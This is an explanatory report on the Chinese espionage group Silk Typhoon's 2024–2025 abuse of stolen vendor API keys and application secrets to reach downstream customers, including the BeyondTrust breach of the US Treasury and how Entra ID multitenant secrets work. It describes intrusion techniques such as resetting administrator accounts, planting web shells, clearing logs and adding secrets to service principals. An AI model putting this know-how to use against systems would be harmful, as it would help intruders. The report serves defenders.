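# Silk Typhoon's use of IT service providers and privileged-access vendors to reach their customers, 2024–2025

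## What happened, and which terms does a reader need?

In 2024 and 2025, a Chinese state espionage group that Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon stole keys and passwords from companies that manage, back up or support other organisations' computer systems. It used them to enter the systems of those companies' customers. The US government attributes the breach of one of those customers, the US Treasury, to the group.

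The cases follow the same broad pattern. A vendor has standing access to many customers' systems because its work requires it. An intruder obtains a credential that the vendor uses to identify itself, such as a key or an administrator's account. The customers' systems then accept the intruder as the vendor, since the credential is genuine and they usually check little else. The security company CrowdStrike calls this a trusted-relationship compromise, meaning a break-in at one organisation to exploit the access that another has granted it. The organisations an intruder can reach through a vendor are the vendor's downstream customers. A downstream customer can have its email stolen this way even if it has patched every machine and trained every employee.

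### A dental practice and its vendors

A dental practice with forty staff and no IT department might use software as a service (SaaS) for its appointment book, payroll and email. Each vendor runs its program on its own cloud infrastructure, and the practice's staff use it over the internet. The email vendor serves thousands of other businesses from the same cloud and gives each one a tenant, which is a separate area with its own users, data and permissions. Tenants are separated mostly by permissions, so anyone holding a credential with permissions in several tenants can move between them without having to break into each one.

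A managed service provider is a firm that looks after other businesses' computers, typically for a monthly fee. A local provider might have sixty small businesses as clients. Its technicians rarely visit them. Instead, they use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which puts a small program on every client computer and lets a technician check the machine, install software and run commands from a distance, often with full administrator rights. Technicians can manage all sixty clients from the same console.

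The provider also looks after administrator accounts, which can create users, reset other people's passwords and switch off logging. It keeps them in a privileged access management (PAM) product, which stores the accounts, lets a particular technician use them for a particular job and records what happened. This is much safer than a spreadsheet of passwords, but an attacker who gets control of the product finds the most powerful accounts of many organisations in one place.

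Some of the work needs no technician. Every night, a backup service copies the practice's mail and patient files. The service cannot answer a prompt on somebody's phone, so it uses an API key, a secret string that proves it may give commands to another service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that one program offers to others.) Anyone with a copy of the key can give the same commands. Many such keys work from any location and stay valid until somebody revokes them.

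If an intruder copies the backup company's key and signs in with it, the practice's mail system records a sign-in by the backup service, just as it did for the real backup the night before.

The remaining term is zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. If the practice's firewall has one, installing updates promptly will not help, because no update fixes the flaw yet.

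### From mail servers to vendors' keys

Silk Typhoon became widely known on 2 March 2021, when Microsoft (2021) reported that the group, which it then called Hafnium, was exploiting four zero-days in Exchange Server, mail software that many organisations ran on their own premises. One flaw let an outsider authenticate as the mail server. Another let the intruder run code with the highest privileges on the machine, and the other two let the intruder write a file to any location on it. The operators then installed web shells, which are small scripts on a web server that let an intruder send it commands remotely. A web shell remains after the flaw used to install it is fixed. The operators used these scripts to copy the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, export mailboxes and pack the results into compressed files that they could take. Microsoft listed infectious disease researchers,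 law firms, universities, defence contractors, think tanks and NGOs as the group's usual American targets.

Microsoft at first described the attacks as limited and targeted. Three days later it reported that other groups had begun to use the same flaws against unpatched servers. A senior FBI official later said the Hafnium campaign had affected more than 12,700 US organisations, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Hundreds of web shells were still on American servers at the end of March 2021, and in April the department announced a court-authorised operation to deal with them. In July the United States and its partners attributed the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security.

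The 2021 campaign was large, but the intruders had to break into each victim's own server. On 5 March 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a more efficient method that it had been tracking since late 2024, in which Silk Typhoon used API keys and credentials stolen from PAM vendors, cloud application providers and cloud data management companies. For the dental practice, these would be the companies that protect the administrator accounts, run the appointment book and keep the backups. Microsoft said the group also targeted RMM companies and managed service providers.

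With a stolen key the group entered the tenants of the robbed company's customers. There it worked through an administrator account, first looking around and then collecting data from the devices it had picked out. Microsoft observed four further techniques:

- using the API key to reset the default administrator account, the one that comes built into a product
- planting web shells
- creating additional users
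- clearing the logs of its own actions

Microsoft did not explain the purpose of each step, but most are easy to infer. Resetting the default administrator account turns a key meant for a program into a login that a person can use. Web shells and new users give the intruder a way back in after the vendor notices the theft and revokes the key. With the logs gone, the customer may never learn which files the intruder opened.

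The group sought information related to Chinese interests, US government policy and administration, legal process, and law enforcement investigations. The downstream victims up to March 2025 were largely in state and local government and the IT sector. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* adds financial institutions, which Microsoft's text does not mention. The two main sectors fit the group's aim fairly well, because state and local governments hold many legal and police records, and an IT company may have customers of its own.

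When a victim ran servers on its own premises, the intruders tried to move from those servers into its cloud accounts. They copied Active Directory, the Microsoft database of an organisation's users and passwords, stole passwords from digital key vaults, and targeted the server that synchronises Active Directory with Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service. They also added their own passwords to applications the victim had already approved, and used those applications to collect email. To hide their location, they routed their traffic through other people's hacked equipment, including Zyxel routers, Cyberoam security appliances and QNAP storage devices.

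Microsoft's account is the main public description of the campaign, and it has large gaps. Microsoft did not name the vendors, say how many victims there were or explain how the group stole the vendors' keys. CrowdStrike gave the account some support in August 2025, when it reported on a group it calls Murky Panda, whose activity matches Silk Typhoon's. In its own investigations, CrowdStrike found at least two cases in which the group broke into SaaS providers, and one in which it broke into a company that administers Microsoft cloud accounts for others. CrowdStrike has been investigating the group's intrusions since 2023, so late 2024 may be when Microsoft noticed the change of method rather than when the group made it.

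### Other ways in

Silk Typhoon also continued its older practice of attacking edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access appliances that sit between an organisation's network and the internet and so have to answer connections from strangers. Microsoft reported that in March 2024 the group compromised multiple organisations through a zero-day in Palo Alto Networks firewalls that gave an attacker full control of the device without logging in. Early that year, Microsoft also saw it breaking into Citrix NetScaler appliances, which manage traffic to an organisation's applications. In January 2025 the group was exploiting a zero-day in an Ivanti product that staff use to connect to the office network from outside. Microsoft alerted Ivanti, which fixed the flaw quickly. Microsoft sees much of this activity as opportunism: the group scans the internet for vulnerable devices and moves fast when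 it finds one, which is part of the reason its list of targets is so long.

The group also used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts so that repeated failures don't lock any of them. It also searched public code-sharing sites such as GitHub for corporate passwords that employees had left there by accident, and some of those still worked.

These methods and the abuse of vendors' access can be stages of one operation. In both of CrowdStrike's SaaS cases, the intruders used a zero-day to get into the provider, then relied on its customers' trust in it. The Hacker News reported in *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) that the theft at BeyondTrust, the remote-support vendor whose stolen key was used to breach the Treasury, also began with a zero-day in another company's software. Such an attack still needs a flaw, but the flaw can be on a vendor's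 machine that the dental practice does not own or know about.

### How this differs from a poisoned update

Journalists and security companies often call such intrusions supply-chain attacks. The phrase also covers a different technique, in which the attacker tampers with a vendor's software and customers install the altered code, usually as a routine update. This happened in 2020 to customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. DeepStrike, a security firm, separates the two and notes that they leave different evidence and call for different containment. It groups Microsoft's findings on Silk Typhoon with attacks involving stolen administrative credentials, abused remote-management connections and hijacked applications that serve many tenants.

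A poisoned update leaves a file on the customer's machines. Investigators can compare that file with a clean copy, write a signature for it and search for it on other machines. When an intruder uses the vendor's valid access, the customer has installed nothing and the vendor's software is unaltered. Investigators may find little beyond a sign-in with the correct key, perhaps at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar network. Checking every update before installing it would not have protected the dental practice. The response is also different, because somebody has to revoke the key and then look for anything the intruder added while it still worked.

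### Timeline

This report also includes the theft at Commvault, a backup company, because it followed a similar pattern. Commvault has referred only to a suspected nation-state actor, and Silk Typhoon's involvement has not been established.

- Late 2024: Microsoft begins tracking Silk Typhoon's use of stolen vendor keys against downstream customers.
- 2 December 2024: BeyondTrust detects anomalous activity in one customer's copy of its Remote Support service, by the account of Cybersecurity Dive.
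- 5 December 2024: BeyondTrust establishes that the intrusion has reached several customers, suspends their copies of the service and revokes the stolen API key.
- 8 December 2024: BeyondTrust notifies the Treasury.
- 30 December 2024: The Treasury Department (2024) reports a major incident to the Senate Banking Committee and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.
- January 2025: Microsoft observes Silk Typhoon exploiting the Ivanti zero-day.
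- 17 January 2025: The United States imposes sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, over the Treasury compromise, with the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) as the announcement.
- February 2025: The Hacker News reports that BeyondTrust has finished its investigation and counts 17 affected customers.
- 20 February 2025: Microsoft tells Commvault of an intruder in its cloud environment, who by Commvault's *Notice* (2025) affected "a handful of customers".
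- 5 March 2025: Microsoft publishes its account of Silk Typhoon's attacks through IT vendors.
- 5 March 2025: The Justice Department announces charges against 12 Chinese nationals, two of them alleged Silk Typhoon members according to CyberScoop's *Silk Typhoon shifted to specifically targeting IT management companies*.
- 22 May 2025: The US cybersecurity agency warns of a possible wider campaign against SaaS companies, in CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault's SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025).
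- July 2025: Italian police arrest Xu Zewei, an alleged member of the group, at the request of the United States.
- 21 August 2025: CrowdStrike publishes its findings on the matching group, in CrowdStrike's *MURKY PANDA* (2025).
- 23 August 2025: An update to Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services* (2025) records that CrowdStrike has retracted its statement that the group exploited a Commvault flaw.
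- 25 April 2026: Italy extradites Xu to the United States, where the Justice Department is prosecuting him over intrusions of 2020 and 2021, including the Exchange attacks.
- 27 April 2026: Xu pleads not guilty in Houston, and maintains that the Italian police detained the wrong man, as Cluley (2026) reported in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*.

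## How did a stolen BeyondTrust key lead into the US Treasury?

Microsoft did not name the vendors whose keys Silk Typhoon stole, so outsiders can check little of its account. The BeyondTrust case is easier to follow because the company published findings, the Treasury wrote to Congress, and reporters learned some of what the intruders had accessed. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged accounts and accessing computers remotely. In December 2024, an intruder used one of the company's API keys to reset passwords in its Remote Support service. The intruder used that service to take control of computers in the Treasury's Departmental Offices, its headquarters.

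### What Remote Support does

Remote Support, formerly called Bomgar, lets IT staff see and operate a computer remotely. Suppose the printer at the dental practice stops working. A technician signs in to the support service and asks to join the receptionist's computer, where a small program has connected to the same service. The service links the two connections, sending the receptionist's screen image to the technician and the technician's keystrokes and mouse movements to the receptionist's computer. If permissions allow, the technician can also copy files, run commands or restart the machine.

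An intruder who gets into the service can do the same things. The program on the receptionist's computer connects outwards, and most firewalls allow outgoing connections but block uninvited incoming ones. These support tools can also keep the program running all the time, so that a technician can repair an unattended machine at night. Antivirus software is unlikely to help, because the intruder is using a program that the organisation installed on purpose.

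Some customers run BeyondTrust's Remote Support themselves on an appliance, a dedicated physical or virtual server. Others use the SaaS version, which BeyondTrust hosts in its own cloud, with a separate instance for each customer. The December 2024 breach involved the SaaS version. A sister product, Privileged Remote Access, gives administrators and outside contractors similar access to servers, and several of the flaws described below affected both products.

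### From an outside application to the Treasury's computers

According to BeyondTrust's final findings, as The Hacker News quoted them, the intruder exploited a zero-day in another company's application and gained access to what BeyondTrust calls an online asset in one of its accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. BeyondTrust has not described the asset, which might be anything from a test server to a website. It has not named the application either, so other companies that use it cannot tell from the findings whether they faced the same attack.

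The intruder obtained an infrastructure API key from the asset. Such a key can be used to manage the systems on which a service runs, for example by starting a server, changing its settings or carrying out a maintenance task. GBHackers, a security news site, reported that the asset contained the key. That is the natural reading of BeyondTrust's statement, but the wording would also fit an asset that could fetch the key from elsewhere. Either way, the intruder could use a machine reachable from the internet to get a key to the systems that served customers. BeyondTrust has not disclosed how it stored the key, how long the key had been valid or when the intruder copied it.

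The key worked in a second AWS account, where BeyondTrust ran Remote Support. An AWS account has its own machines, users and permissions, and by default nobody in one account can access anything in another. Companies divide their work among accounts so that a break-in on a marketing website, for example, does not reach the customer database. BeyondTrust had done this, but the separation gave little protection once the intruder had a key that worked in the second account. The company has not explained what else the key permitted or whether it worked from any location. Restricting the key to BeyondTrust's own network might not have helped much, since the intruder was already on a BeyondTrust machine.

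Next, the intruder used the key to reset local application passwords. A local password belongs to an account that exists only inside one customer's copy of Remote Support, and the software checks it directly instead of relying on the customer's central identity service. A vendor may need the power to reset these passwords, for instance when a customer loses the only administrator login. The intruder already had the vendor's access to the service, and could now also sign in as its customers without knowing their old passwords. Three months later, Microsoft reported that Silk Typhoon had done much the same thing, using stolen keys to reset default administrator accounts. BeyondTrust has not published which accounts the intruder reset, or whether any of them also required a second proof of identity.

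The breach affected 17 BeyondTrust customers, 16 of which remain unnamed. BeyondTrust had about 20,000 customers across all its products, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the number who used the SaaS version of Remote Support is not public. The intruder may have chosen the 17 deliberately, or may have reached only that many before BeyondTrust noticed. The company's investigators found no effect on its other products, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025) from WA SOC, the Western Australian government's security centre.

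GBHackers adds that the breach did not affect the instances BeyondTrust runs under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services. If so, the Treasury's headquarters was using an instance outside the environment meant for federal agencies, presumably the ordinary commercial service.

No one has reported that the intruders needed a further break-in to get from the Treasury's instance to its computers. The Treasury Department told Congress that the stolen key let them override the service's security, remotely access certain users' workstations and read documents those users kept. A workstation that accepts support sessions from a service will accept them from whoever controls the service. CPO Magazine reported that the intruders worked outside business hours, when few people would have been at their desks to notice. The Treasury has not disclosed whether its computers asked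 users to approve a session, a step that may have been the only barrier left by then.

### Detection and notice

BeyondTrust first saw signs of the attack on 2 December 2024, which CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software* gives as the date it began. BeyondTrust confirmed the intrusion on 5 December, and that day it revoked the key and notified the customers it knew to be affected. The date of the theft is not public, so the intruder could have held the key for hours or months.

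The Treasury says BeyondTrust notified it on 8 December, three days after the company notified the customers it knew were affected. Nobody has publicly explained the gap. BeyondTrust may not yet have identified the Treasury's instance as affected. If so, the delay could have been harmful, because revoking a key does not reverse password resets already made with it. GBHackers reports that BeyondTrust detected no unauthorised access after early December, which limits how long any remaining access can have lasted but does not show what happened in those three days.

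BeyondTrust also published its first advisory on 8 December. AFP reported in Fortune (2024) that the Treasury contacted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, after the warning. The FBI also joined the inquiry. On 30 December, 22 days after the notice, Aditi Hardikar, the Treasury's assistant secretary for management, wrote to the Senate Banking Committee. Her letter, which CyberScoop obtained, used the term "major incident", a formal category in federal information-security rules. Hardikar also said that the compromised service was offline and that the department had no evidence of continued access, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024).

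BeyondTrust completed its forensic investigation on 17 January 2025. The last logged update to its public findings was on 28 January (Cashin, 2024, *BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS Service Security Investigation*). Much early coverage therefore predates the account of the third-party application and the two AWS accounts, which may partly explain why a different explanation of the breach took hold.

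### Were flaws in BeyondTrust's own products the way in?

In that explanation, the intruders entered through flaws in BeyondTrust's software. The company did find two such flaws, CVE-2024-12356 and CVE-2024-12686, while it was investigating, on 13 December according to GBHackers. Both are command-injection flaws, in which a program passes outside text to the operating system without checking it properly, so an attacker can insert a command.

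An attacker needs no account to exploit CVE-2024-12356, which scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CVE-2024-12686 scores 6.6 because the attacker must already have administrator rights. That flaw lets the attacker upload malicious files and run commands on the underlying machine, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products*. Both flaws affected Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access up to version 24.3.1. BeyondTrust disclosed CVE-2024-12356 on 16 December and CVE-2024-12686 on 18 December. The company finished patching its cloud instances on 16 December, according to TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*.

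There is a reasonable case that the intruders used two BeyondTrust flaws, CVE-2024-12356 and CVE-2024-12686. CISA added the first to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 December and the second later, and it lists a flaw there only when it has evidence of real attacks. The security company Rapid7, which recreated an attack on CVE-2024-12356, says that flaw was exploited as a zero-day. A January 2025 article in Cybersecurity Dive went further and said the attackers behind the December breach exploited both flaws.

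But CISA's listing does not tie either flaw to the Treasury or to the SaaS service, and it could reflect attacks on customers who ran their own appliances. The January article in Cybersecurity Dive also notes that BeyondTrust had not specifically explained the flaws' role, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the attackers exploited them. Rapid7 notes that the Treasury's disclosure does not mention CVE-2024-12356.

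BeyondTrust's final findings carry more weight because they describe a complete route that needs neither flaw. An intruder who can use a key to reset a customer's password has little need for a flaw that is useful mainly because it works without a key.

The published findings establish that the stolen key gave the intruder access, but the intruder may also have used the two flaws later. Resetting an administrator's password would have given the intruder the rights needed to exploit CVE-2024-12686 and get from the support application to the underlying machine, perhaps to leave something that would keep working after the key was revoked. CVE-2024-12356 could have provided another way in. Alternatively, BeyondTrust's investigators may have found both flaws because they were examining the product more closely than usual, and CISA's evidence may have come from other victims. Logs from the 17 instances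 would probably settle the question, but although BeyondTrust gave logs and other forensic material to the affected customers, outsiders have not seen enough to decide.

Rapid7 found another flaw, CVE-2025-1094, in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database system. It allows SQL injection, in which text that a program should treat as data runs as a database command. An attacker may then be able to run commands on the machine itself. No published evidence identifies PostgreSQL as the unnamed application at the start of BeyondTrust's account, although it is third-party software and the flaw was unknown when Rapid7 found it. Rapid7 found it while studying BeyondTrust's own product, which uses PostgreSQL, whereas the unnamed application led to an asset in a separate AWS account.

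### What the intruders reached

The Treasury has publicly described its losses only in outline. In its letter, it mentioned certain workstations and unclassified documents but did not say how many. CISA said on 6 January 2025 that it had no indication that any other federal agency was affected, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA: No Federal Agency Beyond Treasury Impacted by BeyondTrust Incident*.

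The figures come from Bloomberg, which drew on an agency report and unnamed sources. Many other outlets repeated Bloomberg's figures, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

Bloomberg first reported on 2 January that the intruders had accessed senior officials' computers, in a story Fortune ran as *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025). Details of the agency report followed later that month. According to Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's*, the intruders had got into more than 400 laptops and desktops, many of them connected with senior leaders who worked on sanctions, international affairs and intelligence. They had also accessed employees' usernames and passwords and more than 3,000 files, including travel data, organisation charts, and material on sanctions and foreign investment. They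 had probably stolen much of the data in these files.

Some of the material, described as "law enforcement sensitive", concerned investigations by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC*. The Treasury chairs this committee, which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks.

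In Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach*, Bleiberg and Tarabay (2025) named three of the officials, Secretary Janet Yellen, Deputy Secretary Wally Adeyemo and Acting Under Secretary Brad Smith. One of their sources said the intruders accessed fewer than 50 files on Yellen's machine. The files were unclassified. Engadget calls them classified, but that contradicts the Bloomberg story and is almost certainly a mistake. The intruders did not get into the department's email or classified systems, according to the Bloomberg story, which the South China Morning Post also ran as *Chinese hackers accessed Janet Yellen's computer in US Treasury breach*.

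If the totals are right, the intruders accessed fewer than eight files per computer on average. They would have taken far more if they had been copying everything they could, so they were probably looking for particular documents or ran out of time. The choice of offices suggests they were selective, and it fits the interest in US policy and law enforcement investigations that Microsoft reported.

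Unclassified files of this kind can still be damaging. Advance knowledge of sanctions would let a target move its money, and companies under a foreign-investment review hand over confidential business information. The usernames and passwords could also have remained useful after the support service went offline, until the Treasury changed them.

On email, Bloomberg's sources may have meant only that the intruders never entered the mail servers or accounts. Someone who controls an unlocked workstation can usually read whatever the user has open, so the intruders could still have seen individual messages or saved attachments. The separation from classified systems is easier to understand, because agencies keep those systems on separate networks that a commercial support tool would not normally reach.

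### What BeyondTrust changed

Most of the changes BeyondTrust made public were part of its immediate response. Besides revoking the key, it quarantined the affected instances and gave their owners replacements. On 16 December 2024 Cashin announced that the company had updated the security of its cloud service for customers of both Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access. BeyondTrust gave the affected customers indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that they could search for in their own records, and shared information with law enforcement and with industry groups that exchange warnings. Among other things, it advised customers to use an external identity service instead of local accounts, the kind whose passwords the intruder had reset.

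The reported measures do not address how an internet-facing asset came to provide access to an infrastructure key, or why that key had so much power in the account that served customers. Both were largely within BeyondTrust's control. The company may well have corrected them, but customers deciding whether to keep trusting the service cannot confirm this from the published account.

### Flaws disclosed in 2026

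BeyondTrust disclosed three further sets of serious flaws in 2026, and attackers exploited two of them.

The February flaw, CVE-2026-1731, was another command-injection flaw that an attacker could use without logging in. It affected both Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, rates its severity at 9.9. SecurityWeek reported that attacks began within 24 hours of working exploit code being published on 10 February. On 13 February, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Qualys' *CISA Added BeyondTrust Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) includes a statement in which BeyondTrust acknowledged attempts against a limited number of self-hosted customers.

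CISA later marked the flaw as used in ransomware attacks. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Unit 42 also saw intruders steal data and install backdoors, with targets in finance, law, technology, higher education, retail and health care in at least five countries, and BeyondTrust later traced activity back to 31 January. If so, somebody was using the flaw as a zero-day before the company disclosed it. None of these reports names a group, but the victims were so varied that several groups were probably involved.

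In July, BeyondTrust disclosed two critical flaws, CVE-2026-40138 and CVE-2026-40139, that could let an outsider bypass the login if a customer had configured authentication in particular ways. It patched two less severe flaws at the same time. The company had found the flaws itself, and no exploitation had been confirmed when California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued its warning, *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting BeyondTrusts Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access*. SC Media's *BeyondTrust warns of critical flaws in remote access software* (2026) reported that Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans for vulnerable systems, had counted nearly 2,000 copies of the software reachable from the internet, though the number with the risky configuration may have been much smaller.

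The October case was an espionage operation in which a group that Google calls Armory Castle exploited a zero-day, CVE-2026-102764, on one self-hosted Remote Support appliance on 29 August. A component of the product did not properly check where internal messages came from, so the intruders could place files on the appliance. Greig (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* that BeyondTrust began looking for such activity after an attack on another vendor's devices became public on 27 September, and that Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, also alerted it to a possible flaw. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw on 15 October, 47 days after the known attack.

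The intruders installed a web shell, took full control of the appliance and found a way to obtain every credential stored on it. They also modified files so that their access would survive a restart or configuration reset. On 19 November, Google and Mandiant followed up with *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which describes how the hacking group used another zero-day to get into a VMware vCenter server. Organisations use vCenter to manage their virtual machines from one place, so an intruder who controls it may be able to reach many of a company's computer systems.

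BeyondTrust's working assessment is that the group picks valuable software products in advance and continually uses AI to develop attacks on them. The company had patched all its SaaS customers by 9 October, before the disclosure, but self-hosted customers had to install the update themselves, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (2026). In 2024, the SaaS customers were the ones at risk, because BeyondTrust held a key that worked across their instances. A customer who moves from SaaS to self-hosting therefore depends less on BeyondTrust's internal security and more on its own speed in patching.

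It is unclear whether the group that breached the Treasury was involved in the October attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) describes Armory Castle as a suspected Chinese espionage group that Google formerly tracked as UNC5221. CPO Magazine's coverage of the Treasury breach used UNC5221 as another name for Silk Typhoon, which would mean the same group carried out both attacks. But CrowdStrike's names suggest two separate groups. It has called Armory Castle "Warp Panda" and uses "Murky Panda" for the activity that matches Silk Typhoon. Unless firmer evidence connects them, it is safer to treat them as two Chinese groups that both targeted BeyondTrust's support software.

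## How does a software provider's secret open its customers' cloud accounts?

The key stolen from BeyondTrust worked on systems that BeyondTrust ran. Some software providers hold a secret that gives access to their customers' Microsoft tenants, where the customers keep email and files. This application secret is the password a program uses to sign in. Anyone who copies it can enter every tenant whose owner has approved the program, without using an employee's account.

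CrowdStrike concluded that Silk Typhoon, which it calls Murky Panda, almost certainly took such a secret from at least one SaaS provider and used it to read customers' email. Intruders may also have taken application secrets from the backup company Commvault in early 2025, though nobody has publicly established who they were.

### One backup program and three customers

Suppose the company that backs up the dental practice's email is called Nightcopy and also serves a law firm and a town council. All three customers use Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office suite, so each has a tenant, as does Nightcopy. Entra ID controls who and what may sign in to each tenant.

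Nightcopy first registers its backup program in its own tenant. This creates an application registration, the master definition of the program, which includes an ID and a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading every mailbox. According to Microsoft, each application has only one registration, which stays in the tenant where its maker created it. Nightcopy also marks the program as multitenant so that other organisations can use it.

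When the dental practice signs up, its administrator sees a screen listing those permissions and accepts them, which Microsoft calls consent. Entra ID then creates an identity in the practice's tenant, called a service principal, that represents Nightcopy's program there and holds the permissions the practice has granted. The law firm and the council do the same. Nightcopy's program now has one registration and four service principals, one in each customer's tenant and one that Entra ID created automatically in Nightcopy's own.

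The program still has to prove that it is Nightcopy's. Nightcopy therefore adds an application secret to the registration and keeps a copy on its backup server. Each night the server signs in to the dental practice's tenant as follows:

1. The server sends Entra ID the program's ID, the secret and the ID of the practice's tenant.
2. Entra ID checks the secret against the registration in Nightcopy's tenant.
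3. Entra ID finds the program's service principal in the practice's tenant and looks up its permissions.
4. Entra ID issues a token, a temporary pass for that tenant, which the server presents when it asks for the practice's mail.

For the law firm, the server repeats these steps with a different tenant ID and the same secret. Nightcopy therefore doesn't have to keep a separate password for each customer, and the customers have no password to look after. But an intruder who copies the secret from Nightcopy's server can repeat the steps from another computer to gain access to every customer's tenant. The intruder also needs the program's ID and the tenant IDs, but these aren't confidential.

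The intruder can do only what the customer has consented to let the program do. If the council let Nightcopy back up its files but not its mail, the intruder can't use the stolen secret to read the council's mail. The intruder could add mail to the permissions in Nightcopy's registration, but the change would take effect in the council's tenant only if the council consented again. An intruder therefore gains the most from a program that already has broad permissions in many tenants. Backup programs are good targets because they need to read nearly everything.

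None of this requires a flaw in Entra ID. After the SolarWinds attack, researchers at Secureworks, a security company that Sophos later bought, showed this in Sophos' *Abusing Azure Application Credentials to Attack Supply Chains*. They set up separate tenants for a software publisher and its customer, and had the customer approve the publisher's application as usual. Then, acting as an intruder with administrator rights at the publisher, they added a second secret to the application, used it to get a token for the customer's tenant, and read a user's email there. The first secret kept working because an application can have several valid secrets at once.

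An intruder inside a provider can copy the existing secret or add a new one. Copying leaves the registration unchanged, so the provider may never notice, but the copy stops working when the provider replaces the secret. A new secret keeps working until somebody finds and deletes it, though its addition appears in the provider's logs.

### Why users' multifactor authentication does not stop it

Multifactor authentication requires a person to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The dental practice may require it of all forty employees, but Nightcopy's server signs in to Entra ID at two in the morning with no employee present to give that proof. The practice's administrator may well have used a phone to sign in on the day she approved Nightcopy, but the approval remains in force without any further check on her. Resetting every employee's password would not stop the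 server from signing in.

A program with a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can, while a program with an application permission acts on its own behalf and can read every mailbox in the organisation. Signing in without a user works only with application permissions, which only an administrator can grant.

In the Microsoft blog post *Protecting Workload Identities Using Conditional Access Policy in Entra*, Farooque (2025) reported often meeting organisations that took great care over user accounts but were unaware of the risks from the identities that programs use.

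The practice has few ways to protect itself against a theft at Nightcopy. It cannot change the secret, which belongs to Nightcopy's registration. It can remove Nightcopy's service principal, but that also ends the practice's backups. An organisation can configure Entra ID to accept a program's sign-ins only from approved network addresses, but CISA notes that this works only for single-tenant applications, those registered for use in one tenant. Nightcopy, however, can revoke the secret, which stops new sign-ins with it in all three tenants at once.

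### The SaaS providers in CrowdStrike's investigations

The intrusion that CrowdStrike describes in most detail closely matches the Nightcopy example. The provider used Entra ID to manage its application's access to customers' data. The intruders entered the provider's cloud environment through a zero-day vulnerability and worked out how its software reached the customers. They then signed in to customers' tenants as the application's service principals and read email.

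CrowdStrike says the group "almost certainly" obtained the application's secret. It does not explain why it says "almost", but a likely reason is that investigators saw the sign-ins at the customers and found no direct record of the theft at the provider. Copying a secret from a server may leave little trace, and CrowdStrike says the group deletes signs of its presence. The inference seems sound, because without the secret it would be hard to explain how the intruders signed in as the same application in several organisations' tenants.

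At the other provider, the group also used a zero-day to get in, studied the software and moved on to customers, but CrowdStrike does not say which credential it used. This case therefore supports the general finding about SaaS providers, but not necessarily the one about application secrets. CrowdStrike has not named either company, dated the intrusions or said how many customers the group reached.

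These cases are a small part of the group's known activity. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on such groups, said the company had handled more than a dozen Murky Panda cases in a few months of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike warns of uptick in Silk Typhoon attacks this summer*. That figure covers intrusions of every kind. CrowdStrike considers break-ins through trusted cloud relationships rare and says only a few of the groups it tracks use them. It also says organisations seldom watch for them. If so, these break-ins may seem rare partly because victims don't notice them.

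### What the group did inside customers' tenants

Microsoft's March 2025 report describes related techniques. In most of them, the intruders already control a powerful account in the victim's tenant, perhaps after moving there from the victim's own servers, and use applications to keep their access and copy data.

One method was to add their own password, or secret, to an application the victim had already approved. For example, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at the law firm can add a new secret to Nightcopy's service principal in the firm's tenant and then sign in as Nightcopy. Nobody has to approve anything, because the firm has already granted the permissions. The intruder still has access even if the administrator changes her own password.

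A secret added in this way opens only the law firm's tenant. To reach the dental practice and the council as well, the intruder would have to add the secret to the registration in Nightcopy's tenant. Microsoft does not specify in its description where Silk Typhoon added its passwords, but it advises victims to check service principals for new secrets, which suggests that Microsoft mostly had the single-tenant version in mind.

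Microsoft also saw the group compromise multitenant applications, "potentially" allowing it to move from one tenant to another, but did not say that the group had done so. CrowdStrike's case, published five months later, is firmer evidence that the group moved between tenants.

In some intrusions the group created new applications, usually naming them after legitimate services or giving them names that suggested Office 365. A tenant may list dozens of applications, many of them Microsoft's own, so an administrator could easily overlook one more. But creating an application is riskier for the intruder than adding a password to an existing one, because it adds an entry to the list and someone with sufficient rights has to grant it permissions.

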